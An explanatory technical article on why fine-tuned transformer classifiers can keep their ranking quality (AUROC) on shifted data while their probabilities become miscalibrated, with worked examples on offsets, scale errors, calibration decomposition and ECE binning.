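# Why fine-tuned transformer classifiers can rank well yet give wrong probabilities on new data

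## Scores, probabilities and changes in the data

A transformer classifier can still score positives above negatives on a new kind of data while its probabilities become wrong. Its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 often falls too, even though the order of the items hardly changes. *Baszta*, a report for the company Billennium (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), describes this in a classifier that flags harmful Polish text. On a benchmark unlike most of its training data, the classifier still ranked texts well, but its probabilities for truly harmful texts fell sharply. The source domain is the labelled data a classifier is fine-tuned on, and the target domain is the different data it is later used on.

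### From a pre-trained encoder to a probability

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a sequence of vectors, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described what is still a standard way to turn a transformer into a classifier. They first pre-trained the network, called the encoder, on unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles, partly by hiding tokens and training it to predict them from the words on both sides. They put a special classification token at the start of every input, and the final vector at that position serves as a summary of the whole text. They then added a classification head, a single new layer of weights that turns the summary vector into one number per class. Image transformers work in much the same way, with patches of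 the image in place of words.

In the smaller BERT model, the summary vector has 768 entries, so a two-class head needs only 1,536 new weights, compared with about 110 million in the encoder. Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples of the task, and Devlin and colleagues adjust all the weights in both the encoder and the head. *On the rate of convergence of a classifier* (2021) mentions updating only the task-specific weights, which takes less computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still teaches the same head design, with a constant added for each class.

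The numbers that come out of the head are logits, and they can take any value from minus to plus infinity. With two classes a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability p for the positive class:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or the other way round, z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is therefore the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 means about 0.9, and a logit of −2.2 about 0.1. A higher logit always gives a higher probability, so it makes no difference to the ranking which of the two one sorts by. With more than two classes the softmax function does the same job. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

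pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Many two-class models have two outputs and a softmax. This is equivalent to having one logit and a sigmoid, because the softmax of two logits equals the sigmoid of their difference. For these models, "the logit" means that difference.

Fine-tuning reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1. There is good reason to treat the outputs as probabilities because, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the expected cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. But that result concerns expectations over the distribution that supplied the data. A training set is a finite sample from that distribution, and the target domain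 has a different distribution.

Turning a probability into a yes or no requires a threshold. The threshold is usually 0.5, mostly by convention, which is equivalent to picking the class with the larger softmax output. A threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of errors if the probabilities are right, but that is the right aim only where a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on the benefits and harms of the decision. In their example of surgery for ovarian tumours, the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour might be nine times the harm of operating needlessly on a benign one. If p is the probability of malignancy, advanced surgery is then worthwhile whenever 9p exceeds 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 10%. This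 threshold is right only if about 10% of the patients given a 10% probability actually have a malignant tumour.

### What each measure takes from the predictions

Suppose a classifier gives five product reviews these probabilities of coming from a satisfied customer, which is the positive class.

| Review | Logit | Probability | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.9 | positive |
| B | 1.39 | 0.8 | positive |
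| C | 0.41 | 0.6 | negative |
| D | −0.85 | 0.3 | positive |
| E | −1.39 | 0.2 | negative |

**AUROC** stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from high to low. The area has a simpler reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half:

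AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the two items. Three positives and two negatives make six pairs here. Five are in the right order and one is not (D scores below C), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Nothing but the order enters. Van Calster and colleagues point out that one could divide every probability by 100, so that even a patient at extreme risk would seem safe, and the AUROC would stay where it was.

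**Accuracy** is the share of items on the correct side of the threshold:

accuracy = (number of correct calls) / n.

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier is right about A, B and E and wrong about C and D, so its accuracy is 3/5, or 0.6. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, so review C would count as one error whether its score was 0.51 or 0.99.

**Log loss** is the cross-entropy again, now as a measure on data that the model did not train on. With yᵢ = 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative,

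log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)).

For the five reviews the terms are 0.105, 0.223, 0.916, 1.204 and 0.223, and their average is 0.534. Lower is better.

**The Brier score**, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Here that is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 5, or 0.188, and again lower is better.

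Log loss and the Brier score both use the probability itself and are strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities give a better expected score than any others. For log loss, if an item is positive with true probability q, the expected loss from stating p is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives p = q. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A positive item given a probability of 0.01 has a log loss of 4.6, and one given 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9, with no upper limit. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.98 and 0.998, and the maximum is 1.

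**Calibration** is a property of the probabilities taken together. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write it as

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p,

where s(X) is the probability the classifier gives to input X and Y is the true label. Of all the items given 70%, then, 70% should be positive. Five predictions at five different values cannot test this. The most they allow is a crude check of the average: the mean probability is 0.56, and the share of positives is 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets further on larger samples by grouping predictions of similar confidence.

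The definition requires a score to be right only on average across the items that share it, so a group at 0.7 may well contain some items whose real chance is 0.6 and others at 0.8. Some authors, including Guo and colleagues, use a slightly different definition, in which the predicted class must be correct as often as the model's confidence in it implies. This puts a review at 0.2 (80% confident that it is negative) in the same group as a review at 0.8, so errors can cancel. If 70% of the reviews at 0.8 are positive and 90% of an equal number at 0.2 are negative, the predicted class is right 80% of the time, which matches the confidence even though both stated probabilities are off by ten points.

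Good calibration alone also doesn't show that a classifier is useful. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns every input the same probability. If that probability equals the overall share of positives, the forecast is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate positives from negatives. The next table compares such a forecast with the original predictions and two distorted versions of them that keep the five reviews in the same order.

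| Probabilities for A to E | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.534 | 0.188 |
| Pushed outwards: 0.99, 0.95, 0.7, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.724 | 0.261 |
| Halved: 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.815 | 0.297 |
| Same for all: 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.240 |

Pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1 is close to multiplying all the logits by a common factor (a scale error), and it changes neither AUROC nor accuracy. Halving the probabilities lowers every logit, roughly as an offset error does. This reduces accuracy, because A and B fall below 0.5, but leaves AUROC unchanged. Both distorted versions have worse log loss and Brier scores than the forecast that gives every review the same probability. Flores and colleagues describe AUROC as measuring how the scores would perform if someone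 had ideally calibrated them first. A high AUROC therefore suggests that recalibration could work well, but it is not evidence that the current probabilities are accurate.

### Three ways for the data to change

Calibration always refers to some particular body of data. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated on two samples whose class frequencies differ in the way that label shift describes. To say how two domains differ, researchers split the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y in either of two ways:

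P(X, Y) = P(X | Y) P(Y) = P(Y | X) P(X).

They then ask which factors change between the source (Pₛ) and the target (Pₜ).

**Label shift**, also known as prior probability shift, means that the class frequencies change while the inputs within each class stay the same:

Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y), and Pₛ(X | Y) = Pₜ(X | Y).

A classifier might sort tweets about a politician into supportive and critical. After a scandal, the supportive share might drop from half to a fifth, while supporters and critics each keep writing as they did before. The assumption that only the class shares change is most natural where the class produces the input, as an opinion produces a tweet or a disease its symptoms.

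Label shift changes P(Y | X) even though what counts as supportive stays the same, as González and colleagues explain. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given tweet is supportive change in step with the overall odds. These went from 1:1 to 1:4, so a tweet that had a 70% chance of being supportive (odds of 7:3) now has a chance of about 37% (odds of 7:12), with the same wording. AUROC keeps its value because it compares a random positive with a random negative, and the mix of tweets within each group has not changed. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) makes this point and warns that measures at a fixed threshold can still change. For example, if the classifier is right about 90% of supportive tweets and 70% of critical ones, its accuracy falls from 80% before the scandal to 74% after it.

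**Covariate shift** means that the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same:

Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X), and Pₛ(Y | X) = Pₜ(Y | X).

González and colleagues give the example of Twitter's decision in 2017 to raise the limit on a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. Longer tweets became common, both supportive and critical, but a given text was as likely to be supportive as before. A model that had learned P(Y | X) exactly would therefore stay calibrated, but real models learn it poorly where the source domain had few examples. Even a classifier that is well calibrated on the source can give wrong probabilities on the target, because calibration holds only on average among items with the same score. Suppose the source has equal numbers of short and long tweets scored 0.7, and 60% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones are supportive. The score is then correct on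 the source, because 70% of these tweets are supportive overall. In a target domain with only long tweets, 80% of those scored 0.7 are supportive.

**Concept shift** means that the same input now has a different probability of each label:

Pₛ(Y | X) ≠ Pₜ(Y | X).

In the strict version, P(X) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can occur where people define the classes relative to some frame of reference, as they do for many text labels. For example, suppose the source data count a review with three or more stars as positive, and the target data require four. Every three-star review then changes from positive to negative, although its text stays the same. A classifier whose score rises with the customer's satisfaction would still rank the reviews fairly well, but its probabilities would be too high. Ranking can also fail under this kind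 of change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the limiting case in which every label probability p becomes 1 − p. If all the labels flipped, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 would have one of 0.17.

Moves between real domains mix these kinds of shift. Tweets got longer while opinions of politicians also changed, for unrelated reasons. In the Amazon reviews that González and colleagues use, about 82% of book reviews and about 70% of electronics reviews are positive, if three-star reviews are left out and four and five stars count as positive. When a classifier is fine-tuned on books and run on electronics, the vocabulary and the class balance therefore both change, and perhaps also what customers mean by four stars. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common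 adaptation tasks, and studies a combined form that arises when one follows the other. The pure cases remain useful because each comes with a precise assumption about what stays fixed, and methods that work without target labels need such an assumption to be at least roughly true. The assumption is hard to check, because testing whether P(X | Y) is the same in both domains requires the missing target labels.

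## Why ranking can survive when probabilities fail

Halving or stretching the probabilities of the five reviews left their AUROC alone because no two reviews changed places. The same holds for any classifier on any data, and the proof is short. Let g be a strictly increasing function, meaning that g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b, and replace every score s by g(s). Take a random positive with score s⁺ and a random negative with score s⁻. If s⁺ was higher than s⁻, then g(s⁺) is higher than g(s⁻). If it was lower it stays lower, and a tie stays a tie. Every pair therefore counts exactly as it did before:

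P(g(s⁺) > g(s⁻)) + ½ P(g(s⁺) = g(s⁻)) = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

If a strictly increasing function g transforms the scores, the ROC curve and the area under it stay the same, because a threshold of g(t) on the new scores selects the same items as a threshold of t on the old ones. Log loss and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 can still change.

The proof requires the same function for all items. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that applying a different increasing function to each group of items can change the pooled order. The function must also be strictly increasing, because a flat stretch turns different scores into ties.

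With three or more classes, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can also change how images rank by their probability for a given class. Suppose one image has the logits 0, 0 and −10 and another has 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The first class gets a probability of 0.50 for the first image and 0.45 for the second. Multiplying all the logits by 3 changes these to 0.50 and 0.69, so the second image now ranks above the first, even though the order of the classes within each image stays the same. The discussion below is about two classes.

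### A running example

Imagine a classifier that flags harmful texts, on source data where half the texts are harmful. Among the harmful texts its logit s follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 4. Among the harmless ones the mean is −2 and the variance is again 4. These logits are exactly calibrated. With balanced classes, the odds that a text with logit s is harmful are the ratio of the two densities at s, and the logarithm of that ratio is

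ln(f₊(s) / f₋(s)) = ((s + 2)² − (s − 2)²) / 8 = s.

For normally distributed logits to be calibrated, means of ±2 must come with a variance of 4. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) starts with a normal distribution for the negatives and multiplies its density by eˢ, as calibration requires. The result is a normal distribution for the positives with the same variance, and the two means lie symmetrically around zero. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) restates the rule that the variance is twice the mean. Tripling the logits breaks this rule because the means become ±6 and the variance becomes 36, whereas calibrated logits with means of ±6 would have a variance of 12.

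Now suppose we apply the classifier to a target domain where half the examples are again harmful. It separates the classes just as well there, but its logits are distorted. They may be three times too large (a scale error), too high by 4 (an offset error), or both.

| Logit on the target | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Log loss, harmful texts | Log loss, harmless texts | Log loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
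| s | 0.921 | 84.1% | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| 3s | 0.921 | 84.1% | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| s + 4 | 0.921 | 57.9% | 0.016 | 2.356 | 1.186 |
| 3(s + 4) | 0.921 | 57.9% | 0.004 | 6.566 | 3.285 |
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The figures are easy to check. If one picks a harmful and a harmless text at random, the difference between their logits is normal with mean 4 and variance 8. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the AUROC is

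P(s⁺ − s⁻ > 0) = Φ(4/√8) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921.

By the proof above, it is the same for the other three versions.

Accuracy is measured with a threshold at a logit of 0. This is one standard deviation below the harmful mean and one above the harmless mean, so the classifier gets Φ(1), or 84.1%, of each class right. Tripling the logits doesn't change their signs, so accuracy stays the same. With s + 4, the classifier calls a text harmful whenever s is above −4. It then catches 99.9% of the harmful texts but correctly passes only 15.9% of the harmless ones, an average of 57.9%.

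The log loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)) for a harmful text with logit z and ln(1 + e^z) for a harmless one. Its average over a normal distribution has no simple formula, but it can be approximated numerically. Multiplying the loss by the density at steps of 0.5 in s, adding up the results and multiplying by the step gives 0.356 for s and 0.566 for 3s, both reliable to three decimals. The averages for the offset cases follow from the identity ln(1 + e^z) = z + ln(1 + e^(−z)). Under s + 4, the harmless texts have logits with mean 2 and variance 4, the same distribution as the harmful texts had under s, so their average loss is 2 + 0.356 = 2.356. Under 3(s + 4), their mean logit is 6, so their average loss is 6 + 0.566 = 6.566.

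### A fall in accuracy needs an offset

Overconfidence alone doesn't change a classifier's predictions at a threshold of 0.5. Multiplying every logit by 3, for example, pushes the probabilities further from 0.5 without moving any of them across it. Accuracy stays the same, but log loss rises from 0.356 to 0.566 because the classifier is now far more confident in its wrong predictions. That is still lower than the log loss from always predicting 50%.

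When accuracy at 0.5 has dropped but the ranking is intact, overconfidence cannot be the explanation. The logits must have moved relative to the threshold. With an offset of 4, the typical harmless text has a logit of 2, and the classifier gives it an 88% chance of being harmful. If the logits are also three times too large, the same text has a logit of 6 and the chance rises to 99.8%. Overconfidence did little harm when the threshold was in the right place, but here it nearly triples the log loss, from 1.186 to 3.285, while accuracy stays at 57.9%.

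An offset of −4 gives the same overall figures, but the classifier misses harmful texts instead of flagging harmless ones. Górski and colleagues saw their Polish classifier err in this direction.

The order in which the logits are shifted and scaled affects accuracy. If the final logit is as + b, with a positive, the predicted class changes at s = −b/a, so accuracy depends on the offset relative to the scale. Adding 4 before multiplying by 3 gives 3(s + 4) = 3s + 12, which puts the boundary at s = −4. Adding 4 after multiplying gives 3s + 4, which puts it at s = −1.33, where accuracy is still 79.1%. A given shift in the final logits therefore reduces accuracy less when those logits are large.

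This diagnosis holds only if the ROC curve and the class mix both stay the same. An unchanged area under the curve is not enough, because curves with different shapes can have the same area. Label shift alone can lower accuracy, as with the tweets after the scandal, and moving the threshold may then recover only part of the loss.

### Calibration loss and refinement loss

Log loss rises for two quite different reasons: the probabilities may be wrong, or the scores may carry too little information about the label. One can separate the two exactly. Take all the items to which the classifier gives probability p, and let c be the share of them that are positive. Their average log loss is

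−c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p).

Adding and subtracting the loss that they would have at the correct probability c gives

[c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))] + [−c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)].

The first bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true share c and the stated probability p, which is zero when p = c and positive otherwise. The second bracket is the entropy of the label among items with that score, and p does not appear in it. Averaging over all scores splits the log loss into a calibration loss and a refinement loss.

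In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) credit the general form of this split to Bröcker and prove that the refinement loss is the lowest log loss achievable by replacing each score p with some function of p. The best function replaces p with c, and the calibration loss is the amount by which this replacement lowers the log loss.

For the distorted logits z = 3(s + 4), the true log-odds are s = z/3 − 4. Applying this formula to every score recovers the original calibrated logits, whose log loss of 0.356 is the refinement loss. The calibration loss is the remaining 3.285 − 0.356 = 2.929, so about nine tenths of the loss comes from wrong probabilities that a simple formula could correct. The refinement loss is 0.356 in every version, while the calibration loss is 0.210 for 3s and 0.830 for s + 4. By contrast, always predicting 50% gives zero calibration loss,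 and the whole log loss of 0.693 is refinement loss.

Refinement is related to ranking but differs from it, because any invertible transformation of the scores leaves the refinement loss unchanged, even one that reverses their order. If a bug flipped the sign of every logit in the example, AUROC would drop from 0.921 to 0.079. The refinement loss would still be 0.356, because flipping the signs back recovers the original logits.

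Berta and colleagues also analyse a model that includes the running example as a special case. They assume two normally distributed classes and describe a linear classifier with two numbers. Its "expertise level" measures how well it separates the classes and determines the error rate, while its "confidence level" is the spread of its logits within a class. The classifier is calibrated when the two are equal. In the example, both equal 2 for the original logits, while 3s has an expertise of 2 and a confidence of 6. Temperature scaling can therefore remove the whole calibration loss by dividing the logits by 3. This result assumes balanced and centred classes. Berta and colleagues note that other data also need an added constant. For example, dividing 3(s + 4) by 3 leaves s + 4, which still has the threshold in the wrong place.

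With limited data, searching over every possible relabelling would overfit, so Berta and colleagues estimate the refinement loss as the log loss after temperature scaling. They use this estimate to decide when to stop training, because calibration loss and refinement loss reach their lowest points at different times. On a shifted target domain the estimate would be too high, because temperature scaling cannot remove an offset and the remaining error would be mistaken for poor refinement.

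### Does a high AUROC mean that the probabilities can be repaired?

In the running example a high AUROC goes with probabilities that are completely repairable, and it is tempting to generalise. A theorem by Flores and colleagues seems to support this. It reads AUROC as an average of accuracies over different class frequencies. Pick a calibrated score t at random from balanced data, imagine a population in which the share of positives is 1 − t, correct the probabilities for that share, and measure accuracy at 0.5. The average over all such t is the AUROC. (The theorem as printed has an extra factor of one half. That must be a slip, because a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1 and is also right every time at every class frequency.)

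In the running example, t = 0.5 gives the balanced population and an accuracy of 84.1%. A score of t = 0.88 gives a population with 12% harmful texts and an accuracy of 92.0%, and the average over all scores is 92.1%. But these accuracies require calibrated scores and known class frequencies, and we normally have neither on a new domain. The classifier with logits 3(s + 4) has the same AUROC of 0.921 but an accuracy of only 57.9%. Flores and colleagues add that the class frequencies in the average come from the model's own scores. These frequencies differ between models and were not chosen to match the populations where the classifier will be used.

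Most repairs apply an increasing function to the classifier's scores, which preserves their order. How much these repairs can achieve depends on the shape of the whole ROC curve. The curve's slope at any threshold t is f₊(t)/f₋(t), where f₊ and f₋ are the score densities of the positive and negative classes. When the classes are balanced, this slope equals the odds that an item with score t is positive, so the curve determines every probability that a perfect repair could assign.

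Two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how useful their probabilities are, even after perfect recalibration. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common. One classifier gives a high score to half of the positives and none of the negatives, and a low score to everything else. The other gives a high score to three quarters of the positives and one quarter of the negatives, and a low score to the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. After perfect recalibration, the first gives probabilities of 100% and 33% and has a log loss of 0.477, while the second gives 75% and 25% and has a log loss of 0.562. If the task requires being 90% sure that a case is positive before acting, only the first classifier is useful.

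Where the curve has a dent, a higher score goes with a lower chance of being positive, and no increasing function can correct that. The best it can do is give the affected scores the same probability, as isotonic regression does by fitting the best non-decreasing step function. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original curve, meaning the original with straight lines drawn across its dents. For the five reviews, isotonic regression would give A and B a probability of 1, C and D a shared 0.5, and E a probability of 0. The AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.92 because C and D, which were in the wrong order, would be tied. The improvement is likely to be smaller on new reviews, since it is measured on the same five used for the fit.

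**A test with model routing.** Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, tested what recalibration adds when ranking is the weak point. They trained a small logistic regression, which they call a gate, to predict from an input alone whether a cheap model would do almost as well on it as an expensive one. The cheap model was a decision tree and the expensive one a random forest with 1,500 trees. On labelled held-out data, they then looked for the lowest gate threshold at which they could be 90% confident that at most 20% of the inputs sent to the cheap model would exceed a set tolerance for extra error. Coverage is the share of inputs that go to the cheap model. Averaged over 35 tabular datasets, the results at three tolerances were:

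| Recalibration of the gate | ECE / coverage, tolerance 0.5 | ECE / coverage, tolerance 1.0 | ECE / coverage, tolerance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further step | 0.215 / 24.3% | 0.184 / 44.6% | 0.141 / 66.1% |
| Beta calibration | 0.066 / 24.3% | 0.060 / 42.1% | 0.052 / 65.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 / 24.3% | 0.071 / 42.1% | 0.061 / 64.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.050 / 21.6% | 0.048 / 39.8% | 0.036 / 62.2% |

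Recalibration cut the calibration error to roughly a third of its original value, but coverage either stayed the same or fell by one to five points. At a tolerance of 1.0, a perfect gate would have reached 74% coverage. Uddin and colleagues attribute the gate's shortfall to poor ranking, since its AUROC was only about 0.58. The invariance proof supports this explanation. Their threshold search depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing recalibration cannot change which inputs it selects.

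For the same reason, it is hard to accept their suggestion that coverage fell slightly because recalibration lowered the scores of some borderline inputs. The threshold would have moved down with those scores. Ties are a more likely cause, since isotonic regression always risks creating them. With a gate this weak, the fitted curve may also have been flat or even decreasing on some datasets. The study involved neither transformers nor a change of domain, but the argument about order doesn't depend on either.

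Uddin and colleagues also found that AUROC was a poor guide to whether routing would work at all. At a tolerance of 0.5, their theory guarantees a usable threshold only when AUROC is at least 0.76, even for a ROC curve without dents. The gate had a median AUROC of 0.57 and still routed 24% of inputs, because the inputs with the highest scores were safe often enough. They explain that "feasibility is a local ROC property", while AUROC describes the whole curve.

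**Groups with different offsets.** A target domain often mixes several kinds of data, and each may have its own offset. Suppose half of the texts are forum posts with logits s + 1 and half are chat messages with logits s − 1, and half of each kind are harmful. Within each kind, the AUROC is 0.921. For the pooled figure, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on label bias in clinical machine learning, gives a formula that averages over every combination of groups:

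AUROC = Σ P(group a | positive) × P(group b | negative) × AUROC(a, b),

where AUROC(a, b) compares positives from group a with negatives from group b. Harmful forum posts against harmless chat messages give 0.983, and harmful chat messages against harmless forum posts give 0.760. Each of the four combinations has a weight of one quarter, so the pooled AUROC is 0.897. Most people would be happy with that number. But of the texts with a stated probability of 50%, the forum posts are harmful 27% of the time and the chat messages 73% of the time, and because the two errors cancel, the pooled data look perfectly calibrated at that point.

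Applying a single correction to all the texts barely helps here. Even the best possible remapping of the pooled scores to new probabilities only reduces the log loss from 0.412 to 0.405, while correcting each kind of text separately reduces it to 0.356. Within each kind of text, the offset is calibration loss, which a constant correction removes. When the texts are pooled, most of it becomes refinement loss, because the score alone doesn't show which kind of text it belongs to.

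*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) warns that the pooled AUROC can also fall because of inconsistent scores between groups, even when the classifier ranks well inside each one. It depends on the class mix within the groups too, as the weights in the formula show. If 80% of the forum posts and 20% of the chat messages were harmful, the pooled AUROC would be 0.954. With the shares swapped, it would be 0.821, though the classifier would score harmful and harmless texts of each kind exactly as before. Averaging the groups' separate AUROCs avoids this, but as *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* explains, that average suits only uses where nobody compares scores across groups.

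Flores and colleagues found a similar pattern in predictions of death in hospital, using the public part of a large intensive-care dataset. AUROC was clearly higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The public sample was too small for firm conclusions, and in the full data calibration was quite good and the contrast much weaker. Still, the example shows that predictions can rank patients better in one group while giving that group worse probabilities.

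The sigmoid is strictly increasing, but rounding can create ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output is typically exactly 1 for logits above about 17. With logits of 3(s + 4), this happens to more than half of the harmful texts and about 3% of the harmless ones. These texts are then tied, and the log loss is infinite because the classifier has given some harmless texts zero probability of being harmless. Saving the probabilities to two decimals damages the ranking far more. About 98% of the harmful texts and 55% of the harmless ones are then saved as 1.00, and the AUROC computed from the saved values is about 0.72 instead of 0.921. No recalibration can separate the tied texts. It is better to save the logits, which keep the full order.

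## Measuring the failure and the uses it harms

Measuring calibration on a target domain requires labelled examples from that domain and the classifier's logits for them. Plotting the labels against the logits shows the kind of error, and a few summary numbers show its size.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with what actually happened. To draw one, sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, say 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on. For each bin, work out the mean stated probability and the share of items that are positive, then plot the share against the mean. The points of a well-calibrated classifier lie close to the diagonal. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of items in it:

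ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share positive in bin b − mean probability in bin b|.

For the running example with tripled logits, 3s, five bins give these values:

| Stated probability | Share of texts | Mean stated | Actually harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 44.4% | 2.0% | 12.3% | 10.3 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% | 13.3 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
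| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4.0% | 70.7% | 57.4% | 13.3 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 44.4% | 98.0% | 87.7% | 10.3 points |

The weighted average is 0.102. The points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the usual sign of overconfidence. With logits of s + 4, every point lies below the diagonal. With logits of 3(s + 4), the curve stays near the bottom of the plot almost to the right-hand edge. Only 15% of the texts given a 99.9% chance of being harmful are actually harmful.

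Many papers use the same name for a different diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence in the predicted class. This follows the definition of calibration that Guo and colleagues use. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, call this definition by far the most common one when there are many classes, because checking all the class probabilities at once takes too much data. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the standard measures need only two inputs per example, a confidence and a label for whether the answer was correct.

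With two classes, the confidence version discards useful information. Offsets of +4 and −4 cause opposite errors, which lie on opposite sides of the diagonal in a diagram of the positive class but produce exactly the same confidence diagram. For s + 4, ECE is 0.380 when computed on the probability of the positive class and about 0.335 when computed on confidence, so a paper should state which one it used.

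### Where ECE misleads

Suppose a classifier gives 100 texts a 0.62 probability of being harmful, and 52 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 texts a probability of 0.68, and 78 of those are harmful. The first probability is ten points too high and the second is ten points too low. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, these errors cancel, because the mean probability and the share of harmful texts (130 of 200) are both 0.65. Splitting the bin at 0.65 raises the ECE from 0 to 0.10.

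*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) generalises this with a classifier whose probabilities are alternately too low and too high by a fixed amount c, switching m times across the range. Its squared calibration error is c², but measuring it with K bins gives at most c²K/m. If c is 0.2 and m is 25, the true value is 0.04, but the value measured with ten bins is at most 0.016. A real classifier's errors are unlikely to alternate this often, but mixing subgroups whose probabilities are off by different amounts can hide errors in a similar way.

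Using more bins creates the opposite problem, because each bin holds fewer texts and chance can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 20 texts a probability of 50%, the share of harmful ones will usually differ from 50% by chance, with an average gap of 0.088. With 2,000 texts, the average gap would be 0.009. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance differences in separate bins don't cancel. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread probabilities, Chatterjee and Barber show that the expected squared error is about K/(6n) with K bins and n items. If K grows in proportion to n, collecting more data does not reduce this error.

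The best number of bins depends on the sample size, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations based on image classifiers. In those simulations, bins with equal numbers of items generally gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive an optimal number that grows with the cube root of the sample size. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes a method that uses as many equal-sized bins as possible while the share of positives still rises from bin to bin. Whatever the binning, comparing the ECE of 50,000 source examples with that of 500 target examples is biased against the target. A random subsample of 500 source examples, with the same bins, gives a better comparison.

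Chatterjee and Barber tested how much the bins matter for transformers on new data. They took four ready-made sentiment classifiers, two of them BERT-type models fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews, and ran them on 50,000 Amazon product reviews. They then drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews and compared several estimates with a reference value from the full set. Ten bins worked well for a Twitter model and a multilingual one but were inconsistent for the two film-review models. One bin for every 20 reviews gave values that were too high at every sample size. Their own measure, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the items by probability and averages the product of neighbouring errors,

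(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁).

These products average zero for a calibrated classifier and are positive on average when neighbouring probabilities share an error. rankECE came close to the reference for all four models, but the reference was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate from a large sample, so the test can't show how close rankECE came to the true value.

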